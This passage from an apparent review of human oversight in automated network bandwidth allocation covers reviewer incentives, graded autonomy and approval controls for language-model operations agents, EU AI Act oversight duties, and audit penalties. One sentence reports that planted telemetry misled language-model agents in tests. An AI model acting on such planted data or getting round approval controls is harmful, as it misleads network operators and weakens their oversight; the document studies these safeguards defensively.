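Incentives also affect reviewers' decisions. Alahmadi and colleagues mention that some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards speed. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks tend to report too much because they fear looking incompetent or being fined. A reviewer who is blamed for outages but not for wasted capacity would probably approve almost every request.

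Reviewers also lose skills they rarely use. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practice on a simulator. She points out that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice. She also advises against making the computer fail on purpose to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it.

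These studies count correct judgements and alarms, or describe what people experienced. None measured misallocation, and most concern security, aviation or factories, so it is uncertain how much bandwidth or computing time human review would save on a real network.

### Language-model agents that ask for approval

Operators already give automation different degrees of freedom through access rights, approval procedures and fixed times for changes. Bilal and colleagues apply the same idea to language-model agents. At the lowest level, an agent only reads and summarises information. The next levels allow it to suggest measurements or procedures, then to draft configuration changes, and then to carry out a limited set of them. At the highest level, it changes the network continuously and checks the results itself.

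Each level needs stronger controls than the one below. The agent can propose a change, but separate software that it can't bypass should determine whether the change needs approval and whether it has been approved. Bilal and colleagues also want each organisation to list its low-risk actions, meaning those that engineers have a well-tested way to undo. The list might include moving some traffic for ten minutes, but it would not include a permanent change to everyone's quotas.

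An agent should also detect when it doesn't have enough evidence. Bilal and colleagues illustrate how to test this with 100 replayed incidents, half of which lack information needed for a diagnosis. If an agent stops or calls a person in 42 of the 50 incomplete cases and 6 of the 50 complete ones, it is suitably cautious in 84% of the incomplete cases and unnecessarily cautious in 12% of the complete ones. Both figures matter, because an agent that always called a person would score 100% on the first but overload the reviewers.

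Approval can fail if people are tired, short of time or unsure who is responsible. Bilal and colleagues recommend avoiding repeated requests that contain little information, because people learn to approve them routinely. A good request shows how much of the network the change affects, which checks failed, how uncertain the agent is, and what would make the system undo the change. Long explanations also interrupt people's work, and experienced staff lose more time to this.

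Planted telemetry has misled language-model operations agents in tests, so an agent's summary of the measurements doesn't count as independent evidence.

In a search through August 2026, Bilal and colleagues found no study focused on how people work with such agents over a long period. In existing studies, staff judged whether a diagnosis seemed correct or readable, or operators confirmed that the system had understood a request. These studies don't show whether reviewers become careless after months of good recommendations.

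### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. That includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision, which would be impossible for most allocators.

As adopted in 2024, Annex III of the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. An allocator that only decides how fast downloads run is probably not a safety component, but it is less clear whether one that keeps emergency services connected is.

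These duties don't apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the obligations that the European Commission proposed to postpone. The final amendment is now in force, and according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

### Acting first and auditing later

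Waiting for a person can be worse than letting the system act. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware and raised an alarm. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that switching off such functions is common, because frequent false alarms make security centres unwilling to let software act in ways that might disrupt the business.

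Automatic action is easier to justify for many allocation decisions than for deleting files. A wrong division of bandwidth usually lasts only until the next decision, and the operator can compensate a customer afterwards. Automatic limits on each change can also keep the damage small. Holding 864 legitimate requests a day to catch 10 false ones could easily do more harm than letting the false ones through. Approval in advance makes more sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, as with a large purchase or a permanent change to quotas.

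Later audits can deter cheating even if they cover few cases, provided the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false claim gains a customer €5 and the operator audits one claim in 20. If the operator only takes back the €5, the cheat loses an average of just 25 cents per claim. The total penalty has to exceed €100 to make cheating unprofitable, or about €120 if auditors recognise only 83% of the false claims they examine.

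Penalties of this size work best on customers with a contract or a deposit, since a cheat with a disposable account can abandon it. They also make auditors' mistakes more serious, so an honest customer fined €120 for a genuine surge needs a way to appeal. The operator has to include the time for appeals in the cost of auditing.
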